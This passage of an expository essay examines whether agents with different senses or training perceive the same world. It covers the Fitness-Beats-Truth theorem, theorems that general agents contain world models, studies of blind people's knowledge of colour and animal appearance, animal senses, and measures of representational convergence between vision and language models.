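The best-known result in this literature comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, in which Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies for choosing. They assume a fixed set of world states with known prior probabilities, a fixed map from these states to the organism's perceptual states, or labels, and a fixed fitness function. The organism sees several labels and must choose one. Under the "Truth" strategy, it estimates the most probable world state behind each label and picks the label whose estimated state has the highest payoff. Unlike the all-seeing player in the food game, it can't see the world state directly. Under the "Fitness-only" strategy, it averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind each label, weighted by probability, and picks the label with the highest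 average.

Suppose the red label has three possible causes, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, which are worth 10, 0 and 0 fitness points. Green has three other causes with the same probabilities, which are worth 5, 9 and 9. An agent using the Truth strategy compares the most probable cause of each label, 10 points against 5, and picks red, which yields 4 points on average. An agent using the Fitness-only strategy picks green, which yields 7.4 on average.

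The theorem generalises this. According to the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, if perception involves inferring states of the objective world, a strategy that seeks only expected payoff (Fitness-only) does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state (Truth). *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, which builds on the theorem, gives (|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1) as the lower bound on the probability, over all fitness functions and prior probabilities, that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, where |*X*| is the number of labels. The bound guarantees nothing for two or three labels, but it is a third for four and about 98% for a hundred.

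The theorem gives the interface theory less support than Hoffman and his colleagues think, because both strategies use the same labels and the same probabilities. The Truth strategy loses because it selects one state of the world and ignores the chance that this state is the wrong one. An agent that cared about truth could keep the whole range of possibilities in mind and then choose exactly as Fitness-only does. The theorem therefore shows that discarding uncertainty before considering the payoffs is a mistake, but it leaves open whether an organism's categories correspond to anything in the outside world.

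Natural selection can wire a value directly to each label, so a Fitness-only organism needn't hold any probabilities as long as the payoffs stay the same. But when its needs change, an organism with the value of green wired in has no information to work out a new value from.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

Hoffman's case rests on the theory of evolution, which biologists built by observing organisms, fossils and DNA. If perception doesn't show us the world as it is, those observations no longer seem to be good evidence, and the argument loses its main premise. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later statement of Hoffman's view, acknowledges the problem and asks how the view can fit with a theory about organisms that evolve in time and forage in space.

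Prakash and colleagues argue in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that evolution has an abstract core of variation, selection and retention. This algorithm, which they call "Universal Darwinism", applies to anything that varies and gets copied, and does not depend on organisms or DNA. Their theorems use only the algorithm, a set of world states and a payoff function.

The reply works against people who defend accurate perception by appealing to natural selection. They already accept the algorithm, and Prakash and colleagues can argue that it doesn't support their conclusion. That argument doesn't require belief in physical organisms. The reply works less well for the positive claim that space and objects are mere icons. The algorithm doesn't establish that natural selection actually produced us, or what our payoffs are. Establishing those things takes evidence such as the range of oxygen people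 can survive in, which comes from instruments that people read with their eyes. *Interfacing consciousness* puts the probability that an apple I see is really there, however I observe it, at "almost certainly zero", but an abstract algorithm and a count of possible functions are weak support for that figure.

### One set of labels for many goals

The interface results so far assume a single payoff function. In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh conceded that organisms may have several, but they saw no principled reason why having more would lead to true perceptions. They left the question open until someone modelled it.

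The agent in the two-label example could also have a second goal, under which the quantities give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Goal | Payoffs for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Labels that keep order: {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Labels that track the first payoff: {1, 4} and {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medium amount | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 10 |
| As much as possible | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

The payoff labels are useless for the second goal and the order labels are useful, but the agent shouldn't necessarily switch to them. Compared with choosing blindly, the agent gains 5 from the payoff labels each time the first goal comes up, but only 1 from the order labels each time the second does. If the payoffs are in the same units, the second goal has to come up more than five times as often as the first before the order labels are better overall.

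Order labels have a clearer advantage when goals vary widely. Suppose there are four quantities and four equally common goals, each with a different favourite quantity. The favourite is worth 10, its immediate neighbours 5 and anything further away 0. The average payoff is 7.5 with order labels and 6.25 with payoff labels. No other way of dividing the four quantities between two labels does as well as the order labels. Neighbouring quantities have similar payoffs under every goal, so labels that group them together are a good compromise.

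Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating evolution. Each of 1,000 agents saw each of a resource's eleven levels as one of two colours. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, and those that earned more left more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations in the colouring. An agent always knew which payoff function applied and could choose the better colour for it, but it could not change how the levels were coloured. Every payoff function rose over some levels and fell over others. Berke and colleagues called a colouring *veridical*, or true to the world, if each colour covered an unbroken run of levels, as only about 1% of the possible colourings do.

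With one payoff function, the most common colouring after 1,500 generations was veridical in 8% of the simulations, which largely reproduces Hoffman's result. That share rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The difference between goals mattered more than their number. With two functions that hardly overlapped, the most common colouring was veridical in every simulation, but with two nearly identical functions it was veridical in only 10%.

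Berke and colleagues' definition of veridical is too weak to support their conclusion that people, with their countless goals, see the world as it is. It only requires the two colours to be in the right order, so a colouring can divide the levels after the second or after the fifth and still pass. Two agents could both pass and still disagree about where red ends. In practice, having many goals also narrowed where the division fell, since with 2,000 functions 82% of the final agents divided the levels nearly in half.

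The result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as evidence that human perception works this way, since a line still looks longer after you have measured it. They acknowledge that this is controversial and make their argument conditional on it, but a machine doesn't have to meet that condition. Engineers could give a robot a separate vision program for each job, and each program could be an interface in Hoffman's sense. Berke and colleagues also note that an agent which perceives along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote some dimensions to single tasks. A single network that has to use the same internal categories for many tasks is closer to what they simulated. Roberto the lawnmower more closely resembles their example of a dung beetle, which may have only one goal for its ball of dung.

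### What a competent agent must have learned

Berke's agents evolved toward order in a very simple world. Two theorems from Google DeepMind apply to much richer worlds and have a stronger conclusion. They state that an agent that copes well enough with change, or with enough different goals, must have learned a model of its environment. The older "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is weaker, though it has a reputation for proving something similar. The "model" it guarantees may be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state.

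Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision on partial information and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. They assume that:

- the decision does not itself change the parts of the environment that affect the payoff, as when a program classifies an image;
- the best decision depends on what the environment is like;
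- someone may alter any relevant variable, or mix such alterations at random, and the agent is told what has changed;
- the agent still decides nearly as well as possible after every such change, without retraining.

Under these assumptions, with some finely tuned exceptions, one can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model is a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities of the effects. The diagram includes *latent variables*, which nobody observes directly but which explain the observations. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is perfect. Otherwise it may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall as long as the shortfall is small.

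Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment she hasn't worked with. If she makes good decisions there at once, and would do so after any other such change, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The proof derives this knowledge from the points at which her decisions change. If we told the doctor that some share of the patients had received the treatment, and raised that share until her decision changed, the share at which it changed would carry information about what the treatment does.

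*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what happens next stay constant. Each goal is a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such chains, like "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and report it". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's, though the proof uses only a small selection of these goals.

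In this theorem "model" means an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate *P̂* that one can extract from the agent's choices satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that succeeds half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 10.5 percentage points of the truth if the agent can handle chains of 51 sub-goals. With 501 sub-goals, it is within about 3.3 points. The method works by offering the agent either-or goals and recording which alternative it pursues. Similarly, one could learn how often a gambler thinks a bent coin lands heads by asking whether he would rather bet on more or fewer than 30 heads in 100 throws. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities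 with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities, so competence at immediate tasks is not evidence of a world model in this sense.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and Everitt expected their own theorem to hold when decisions affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up with that result in its title.

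People do not always behave like the agents in these theorems. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* reports two experiments that varied how useful it would be to learn the causal structure of a changing environment. Participants did not build causal representations of it. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt, whose conclusion applies only to agents that do well after every relevant change, but it suggests that an agent can get by in many situations without meeting that standard.

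### Shared predictions or shared categories

If two agents met the conditions of one of these theorems in the same environment, we could extract nearly the same model from each. This limits how far apart their realities could be, and it applies most directly to differences in priority. For example, apples on the lawn affect how well Roberto mows, so a mower that kept working through every change in their number would have to have learned about them. But Richens and Everitt's model covers only variables that affect the payoff. The 2025 theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events, so a competent agent can be ignorant of things that hardly ever happen.

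The theorems give much less support to the idea that different agents organise what they represent in the same way, because the person who states the theorem chooses the states or variables, and the extraction method gives its results in those terms. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the true dynamics of the environment rather than the agent's subjective model, and they make no claim about how the agent uses what it has learned. If one assumes instead that the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, but still as probabilities over states that the theorist has listed. Whether anyone can determine which concepts the agent itself uses is a question about translation.

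Their comparison of the two theorems shows that accurate predictions can leave causal structure undetermined. Suppose each state of the environment consists of two variables, *X* and *Y*, which change together. An agent can achieve every goal perfectly if it knows how likely each combination of values is after each action. In almost all cases, these probabilities are compatible with *X* causing *Y* and with *Y* causing *X*, and the agent doesn't need to know which is true unless it must keep performing well when someone interferes with *X* alone. This is somewhat encouraging for realists, because agents facing harder demands must model more structure. But even agents with complete causal models can store the same facts in different forms.

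Two robots can store the same information in different forms. One might record its position as metres east and north, another as its distance and direction from the charger. Each can calculate what the other has stored, and both can predict where a given movement will take them. The second can drive back to the charger without any calculation, while the first can more easily tell which room of a rectangular building it is in. When time and memory are limited, the better form is the one that lets the robot do its most frequent tasks with little of either.

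## What people with missing or added senses show

Unlike the two robots that record the same position in different coordinates, people blind from birth are a real case. They live among sighted people, speak the same language and handle the same objects, but their own senses give them no information about colour. Comparing them with sighted people comes close to an experiment in which only one sense differs.

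*Aligning sensations* quotes a passage from 1690 in which John Locke describes a studious blind man who boasts that he finally understands what scarlet is, and says it is like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that nobody can get such an idea from words alone. He also supposed that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow and take "yellow" to be a texture. But in the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, already knew that colours belong to physical things and that only eyes can detect them.

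Blind adults also know how colours relate to one another. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind “See” Colour*, asked people how alike various colours are and used their answers to make a map with similar colours close together. For people blind from birth, the map was roughly Newton's colour circle, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. Earlier results were less clear. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) had people rank how similar nine colours are, given only their names, and every totally blind participant fell outside the range of those with normal colour vision.

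Saysani also tested people with severe red-green colour blindness. When they judged coloured cards, the red-green dimension of their map collapsed. When they judged spoken colour words, their map did not differ significantly from that of people with normal vision. Printing the colour's name on each card brought back part of the lost dimension. Language had evidently taught them how red and green are related, although their eyes could not tell the two apart. But someone who can't see the difference still needs a label, a device or another person to find out whether a particular card is red, even if they know the whole colour circle.

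### What blind people know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. In the main task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the results of the blind and sighted groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

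| Animals sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people named their piles (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The index in the last column is higher when people use fewer words and agree on them. So colour was the easiest property to put into words and the one on which blind and sighted people agreed least.

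Blind and sighted participants agreed most about broad classes of animals. When grouping by shape, both separated birds from sea animals and from four-legged land mammals, but only sighted participants put gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths in a separate group from deer and lions. Their average size rankings were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. But only sighted participants consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows.

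Blind participants' answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Between 30% and 50% of them wrongly said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More blind than sighted participants (55% against 20%) correctly said that sharks, which are fish, have scales. These scales are too fine to see easily. In a task to pick which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted participants chose the wolf, while most blind participants chose the gorilla, the only primate.

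A gap in access had therefore led blind participants to organise animals more by kind and less by individual looks. Yet people with the same senses can differ in a similar way. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also disagree about which birds are alike. It adds that sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare animals by their looks, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. Organising animals differently from sighted city-dwellers need not be a result of blindness, and it need not be worse.

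People who lack a sense can also give less weight to the facts it provides, even after they have learned them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to group the foods. They knew that bananas are yellow, but that fact has little use for someone who can't pick out bananas by colour.

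### Facts from talk or inference from kind

Kim and colleagues compared two explanations of how blind people learn what animals look like: remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", or inferring appearance from the kind of animal. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should do best on colour, which sighted people describe most easily, but they did worst on it. Kim and colleagues therefore favoured inference, since you can infer a good deal about an animal's shape and skin from knowing that it is a bird, but almost nothing about its colour.

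Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) object in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that people rarely say what everyone can see. In a large collection of film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often with an animal was untypical for 23 of the 30 animals. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant". Blind people might therefore be remembering the colours they hear, which are often the wrong ones. In *Reply to Ostarek et al*, Kim and colleagues answered that blind participants still named typical colours more often than untypical ones, so they can't simply be counting which words occur together. Presumably the participants understand that a "red panda" is called red because it differs from other pandas.

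Word patterns in text do capture some of the knowledge, however. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan used algorithms that learn word meanings by predicting which words appear near each other. The resulting similarities between animals correlated with the judgments of blind and sighted people, although the algorithms had no explicit means of inference. Kim and colleagues point out in *Reply to Lewis et al* that the algorithms also made mistakes people never made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

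All three groups of researchers regard language as a main source of the knowledge, so their dispute is narrower than it may seem. Ostarek and colleagues reasonably point out that blind people must learn from someone that a crow is a bird before they can infer that it has feathers. The three groups still disagree about how much people work out for themselves, and the best test is an object that nobody has ever described.

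*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) used invented objects to compare how blind and sighted people reason about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that 20 blind and 19 sighted participants imagined a remote island with green gems that supply power and yellow devices that spray chemicals in the home. They then judged whether the next object of each kind would have the same colour. Both groups expected a shared colour for natural objects and for artefacts whose colour serves a purpose, but less so for other artefacts. They also agreed about real objects, expecting two strawberries or two stop signs to match more than two books. However, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while practically all the sighted participants did.

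Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, found something similar when they asked people how many colours an object was likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and a sighted participant's at 0.72. When asked about the fairy-tale book, one sighted participant mentioned the colourful books at home, while a blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participants may have heard people describe such books, so this is weaker evidence of inference than the island experiment.

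These results suggest that descriptions from people who have a sense can teach someone who lacks it about some properties better than others. The listener can work out a property that is connected to kinds, causes and purposes they already understand. Properties that vary without such connections, like the colours of animals, must be learned one fact at a time, and speakers often leave these facts out because they take them for granted.

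### Gaining sight, or a sense of north

In 1688 the Dublin lawyer William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then became able to see, could tell which was which just by looking.

In a study published in 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested whether people who gain sight can recognize by sight a shape they have only touched. According to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, the participants were five children aged 8 to 17 who had little or no sight before treatment. Soon after surgery, each child examined a shape built from toy blocks and then picked out the same shape from a pair. The children were right 98% of the time using touch throughout and 92% using sight throughout. When they felt the first shape and then had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the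 time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the children took the test again later, one after only five days, and did far better.

The philosopher John Schwenkler disputes reading the first result as a "no" to Molyneux's question. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* reports his argument that the children could have matched shapes by sight from simple features, such as the number of lines, without yet seeing them as solid shapes. In that case, they failed to match seen shapes to felt ones because their sight was immature, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done so at once with mature sight.

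The rapid improvement is more useful for comparing differently built agents. Philipona's simulated rat recovered the structure of space from scrambled signals, which suggests that sight and touch could each reveal the same structure. But an agent could find that structure through both senses without knowing which visual pattern goes with which feeling in the hand. The children apparently learned this in daily life, where they could look at things while holding them.

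Other researchers have given people a sense that humans lack. Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues built a belt with a ring of motors, and the motor facing north always vibrates. In their 2005 study, four people wore it for six weeks. The signal improved their performance in orientation tasks, but only two reported a change in the quality of their experience. In a larger 2016 study by König and colleagues, participants trained for seven weeks and reported that they perceived space differently and had more trust in their ability to find their way.

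The evidence that such a signal becomes a new sense is weak. The groups were small, and wearers who know what the belt is supposed to do may expect to feel different. In another experiment, König's group seated untrained, blindfolded people on a rotating platform and translated the rotation into vibrations. If the participants had merged the vibrations with their own sense of turning, their judgments should have become more precise. The results better fitted a model in which they used one source or the other at any given moment. The belt certainly lets its wearer tell where north is, but it is much less clear whether it changes how people organise space.

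### Senses in other animals

People can ask a blind person what red means, but they have to discover the senses of other animals by experiment. Biologists tested whether bees see ultraviolet light by training them to expect food at lights of particular wavelengths and watching which wavelengths they could pick out. Ultraviolet cameras then showed the patterns on flowers that bees can see.

The discovery of echolocation took more than a century. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still avoid obstacles, and Louis Jurine found that bats with plugged ears could not. The bats were using their hearing, but they seemed to fly in silence. In 1938 Donald Griffin and George Pierce picked up their calls with a detector for sounds too high for people to hear.

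The magnetic sense of migratory birds is further from anything in human experience. In the 1960s Wolfgang Wiltschko and colleagues used electric coils to turn the magnetic field around caged European robins, and the birds changed the direction in which they tried to leave. In 1972 Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko reported that robins ignore the polarity of the field, which a compass needle uses to distinguish north from south, and instead use the angle at which the field lines tilt relative to gravity. A robin therefore tells "towards the pole" from "towards the equator", a distinction that an ordinary compass does not make.

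People had used compasses to detect the magnetic field long before anyone studied robins, but they divided directions in a human way. Researchers had to change the field's tilt and polarity separately to discover the birds' own categories. Their success is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand an unfamiliar agent, because the robins couldn't explain anything and weren't trying to be understood. But establishing this one distinction took years, and biologists still disagree about how the birds detect the field.

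### Knowing how a bat perceives and knowing what it feels like

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that research of this kind leaves out what an experience is like for the one having it. If a bat is conscious, there is something it is like to be one. But a bat perceives mainly by sonar, which is unlike our own senses, and we can only imagine its experience by drawing on ours. Picturing ourselves flying at dusk and catching insects in our mouths would show us what it is like for a person to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought more physiology wouldn't solve the problem, because science becomes objective by leaving particular points of view behind, and an experience exists only from a point of view.

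Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping and listening to the echoes. Nagel conceded in a footnote that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's finer sonar. He also suggested looking for concepts that could explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought such concepts would capture the structure of perception better than its quality, and he had little hope for comparisons like the one in Locke between scarlet and the sound of a trumpet.

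In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell agrees that studying a bat's body can't reveal what its experience is like, but thinks we can learn how an experience is organised and what it leaves out. For example, people usually smell baking bread without smelling where it is. Dogs can sense the direction of an odour by comparing what reaches each nostril, so a dog that could reflect on its experience might find a smell without a location inconceivable. Yetter-Chappell infers the structure of an experience from a match between what a creature reports and how its senses work. This inference is weaker for a robin, which can't report its experience.

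Learning the structure of another agent's world is different from sharing its experience. The colour circle, the sorting of animals and the robin's compass suggest that an agent can learn a great deal about distinctions it cannot sense, but they don't settle whether it can share the experience of an agent that senses them. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza, quoted in Medical Xpress (2019), says that science doesn't know how to address private experience, although blind people understand "red" much as everyone understands "justice". The belt comes closest to addressing shared experience, because its wearers do experience something new. But they feel a buzzing at the waist, and nothing suggests that a robin feels anything similar.

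### What blind and sighted people share

Results from blind people are probably too favourable a guide to how well people and machines would understand each other, partly because blind and sighted people have brains organised on the same plan. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that brain regions specialised for living things were preserved in people born blind, even though they judged the similarity of birds differently from sighted people. Touch also gives both groups similar access to objects they can hold. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but not for objects they could pick up.

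People who can see a colour and people who can't also have mostly the same goals. Both need to know which fruit is ripe and why a stop sign should stand out, so the reasons for a colour make sense even to someone who will never see it. A machine could have the same information but no need to know whether fruit is ripe.

Blind people's greatest advantage in learning about colour is language. Sighted people have already named and compared colours, and blind children hear those names and comparisons every day. A model trained on text shares some of this advantage. The text-only version of GPT-4 that Hauptman and colleagues tested gave estimates of how colourful objects are that were fairly similar to people's. An AI that detected a property no person had ever sensed would have no such vocabulary for explaining it to us. Our position would be more like the Wiltschkos' with their robins, except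 that the AI could answer questions, though we might not yet know which ones to ask.

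## Whether models trained on images, text and sound converge

Neural networks allow a stricter comparison than blind and sighted people do, because blind people learn about colour from sighted people, who have much the same brains and goals. Researchers can train one network only on images and another only on text, then inspect the internal activity of both. If the two networks arrange the same items in the same way, one obvious explanation is that images and text come from the same world.

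A network encodes each input as a *representation*, usually a vector of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each network has its own axes, so researchers cannot directly compare the positions of points in two networks. Instead, they check whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. They call the degree of match *representational alignment*, which is unrelated to whether an AI system's goals match ours.

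### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Early comparisons of this kind mostly involved vision models. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the wider claim to early 2023, when researchers did not know why larger models trained on more data did better at many tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know things only by the shadows they cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models recover more of the reality that casts them.

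Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less choice. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation for its training objective, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and larger ones should do so more strongly. The first reason fits a result from Berke and colleagues, whose simulated agents divided up a resource in more similar ways when they had more goals. The second supports convergence only if different objectives have similar best representations, which is close to what is in dispute.

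They also prove convergence for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, and every kind of observation, whether picture or sentence, matches the events one to one. A network in this world receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. This method is called *contrastive learning*. Its best solution gives two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

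log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

plus a constant, where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. If thunder and lightning occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so the pictures occur together exactly as often as the sentences do. An image network and a text network must then arrive at the same similarities.

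Huh and colleagues tested this on colours, treating two colours as similar if they often appear within four pixels of each other in photographs. The resulting arrangement roughly matched the one people perceive, and so did an arrangement taken from language models' representations of colour words. This may help explain how Saysani's blind participants could reconstruct most of the colour circle from language.

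Real observations don't match events one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey a belief in the freedom of speech. They accept that two models can't converge if they have access to fundamentally different information, and suggest that the information their inputs share limits how closely they can align. The controversial part of their hypothesis is its implication that capable systems with enough of the same information will also organise it in the same way.

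### Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They fed the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that two models have in common:

*m* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

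Here *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of neighbours, and *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) are the neighbours of item *i* in models A and B. The score is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 if no item has a neighbour that appears in both.

Suppose eight captioned pictures show a Mini, a jeep, a poodle and a terrier, each from the front and from the side. Both models place the cars far from the dogs. Within each group, the image model puts pictures with the same viewpoint closest together, while the language model does the same with captions about the same make or breed. With *k* = 1, the image model pairs the Mini seen from the front with the jeep seen from the front, and the language model pairs it with the Mini seen from the side. They disagree like this about all eight pictures, so *m* = 0. With *k* = 3, each car's neighbours are the other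 three car pictures in both models, and likewise for the dogs, so *m* = 1. The same two models can therefore get the lowest or highest possible score depending on *k*.

In the Wikipedia test, language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. Similarly, in an earlier comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more of 19 visual tasks were also more alike. But the highest alignment score between language and vision models was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and perfect alignment is noise or a sign of major differences.

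### Agreement that arises by chance

Other measures take in every pair of items, near or far. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, starts from a table of each model's similarities between all items. If *K* and *L* are the two tables after subtracting averages, then

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub> *L*<sub>*ij*</sub> / √( Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub>² · Σ *L*<sub>*ij*</sub>² ).

Large entries affect the score most, so it mainly reflects the few directions in which the items vary most. *Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, lists the distance between every pair of items in each model, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and correlates the two rankings. Swapping two small distances in one ranking can therefore lower the RSA score as much as swapping two large ones.

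The eight pictures show how much this matters. Suppose that in both models the first coordinate is 3 for cars and −3 for dogs, and the second is either 1 or −1. In the image model, the second coordinate marks the viewpoint, while in the language model it separates the Mini and the poodle from the jeep and the terrier.

| Measure | Score for the eight pictures |
|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 0 |
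| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 3 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.99 |
| RSA | 0.76 |

CKA is nearly perfect because both models separate cars from dogs, and this difference is by far the largest.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways larger models can score higher on similarity without having more in common. The first affects measures like CKA. Two unrelated sets of vectors match to some extent by chance, and this chance match grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Wider networks produce vectors with more dimensions, so they can look more alike for that reason alone. The nearest-neighbour score is much less affected because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) regardless of the number of dimensions.

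The second problem comes from searching for the best match. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should resemble which layer of a vision model, so researchers commonly compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if every resemblance is accidental.

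Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining match is accidental. They repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. A score below the threshold becomes 0, and a score above it becomes

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, shrinks to about 0.17.

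After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence from global measures disappeared. Vision and language models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on neighbourhood relationships. This is a much weaker claim than convergence on one shared model of reality. The result is less surprising given that Huh and colleagues had also seen only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity that a model assigns to two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

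### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1%. In such a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models may have the same neighbours for a picture because the collection contains no closer matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but drew the neighbours from much larger collections.

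Agreement between an image model and a language model on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The two models therefore agree fairly well about which 150,000 pictures out of 15 million are roughly similar to a given one, but hardly at all about which ten are most similar.

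An agreement of 0.008 is still far above the level expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection of that size. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two image models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of the same size, so a large collection does not by itself push the agreement between imperfectly matched models close to zero. This comparison somewhat favours same-type pairs, because both models receive an identical picture or caption, whereas in a mixed pair one model receives a picture and the other receives a caption that leaves out much of it.

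To find out how much missing information matters, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini model describe photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, in up to 500 words each. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between image and language models, as Huh and colleagues had found with richer captions. But agreement stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words, well below the level between two vision models. It reached 83–92% of that level on CKA and only 51–58% on RSA. CKA is also higher than RSA in the toy example, because the models there agree about the big division but not about the small ones.

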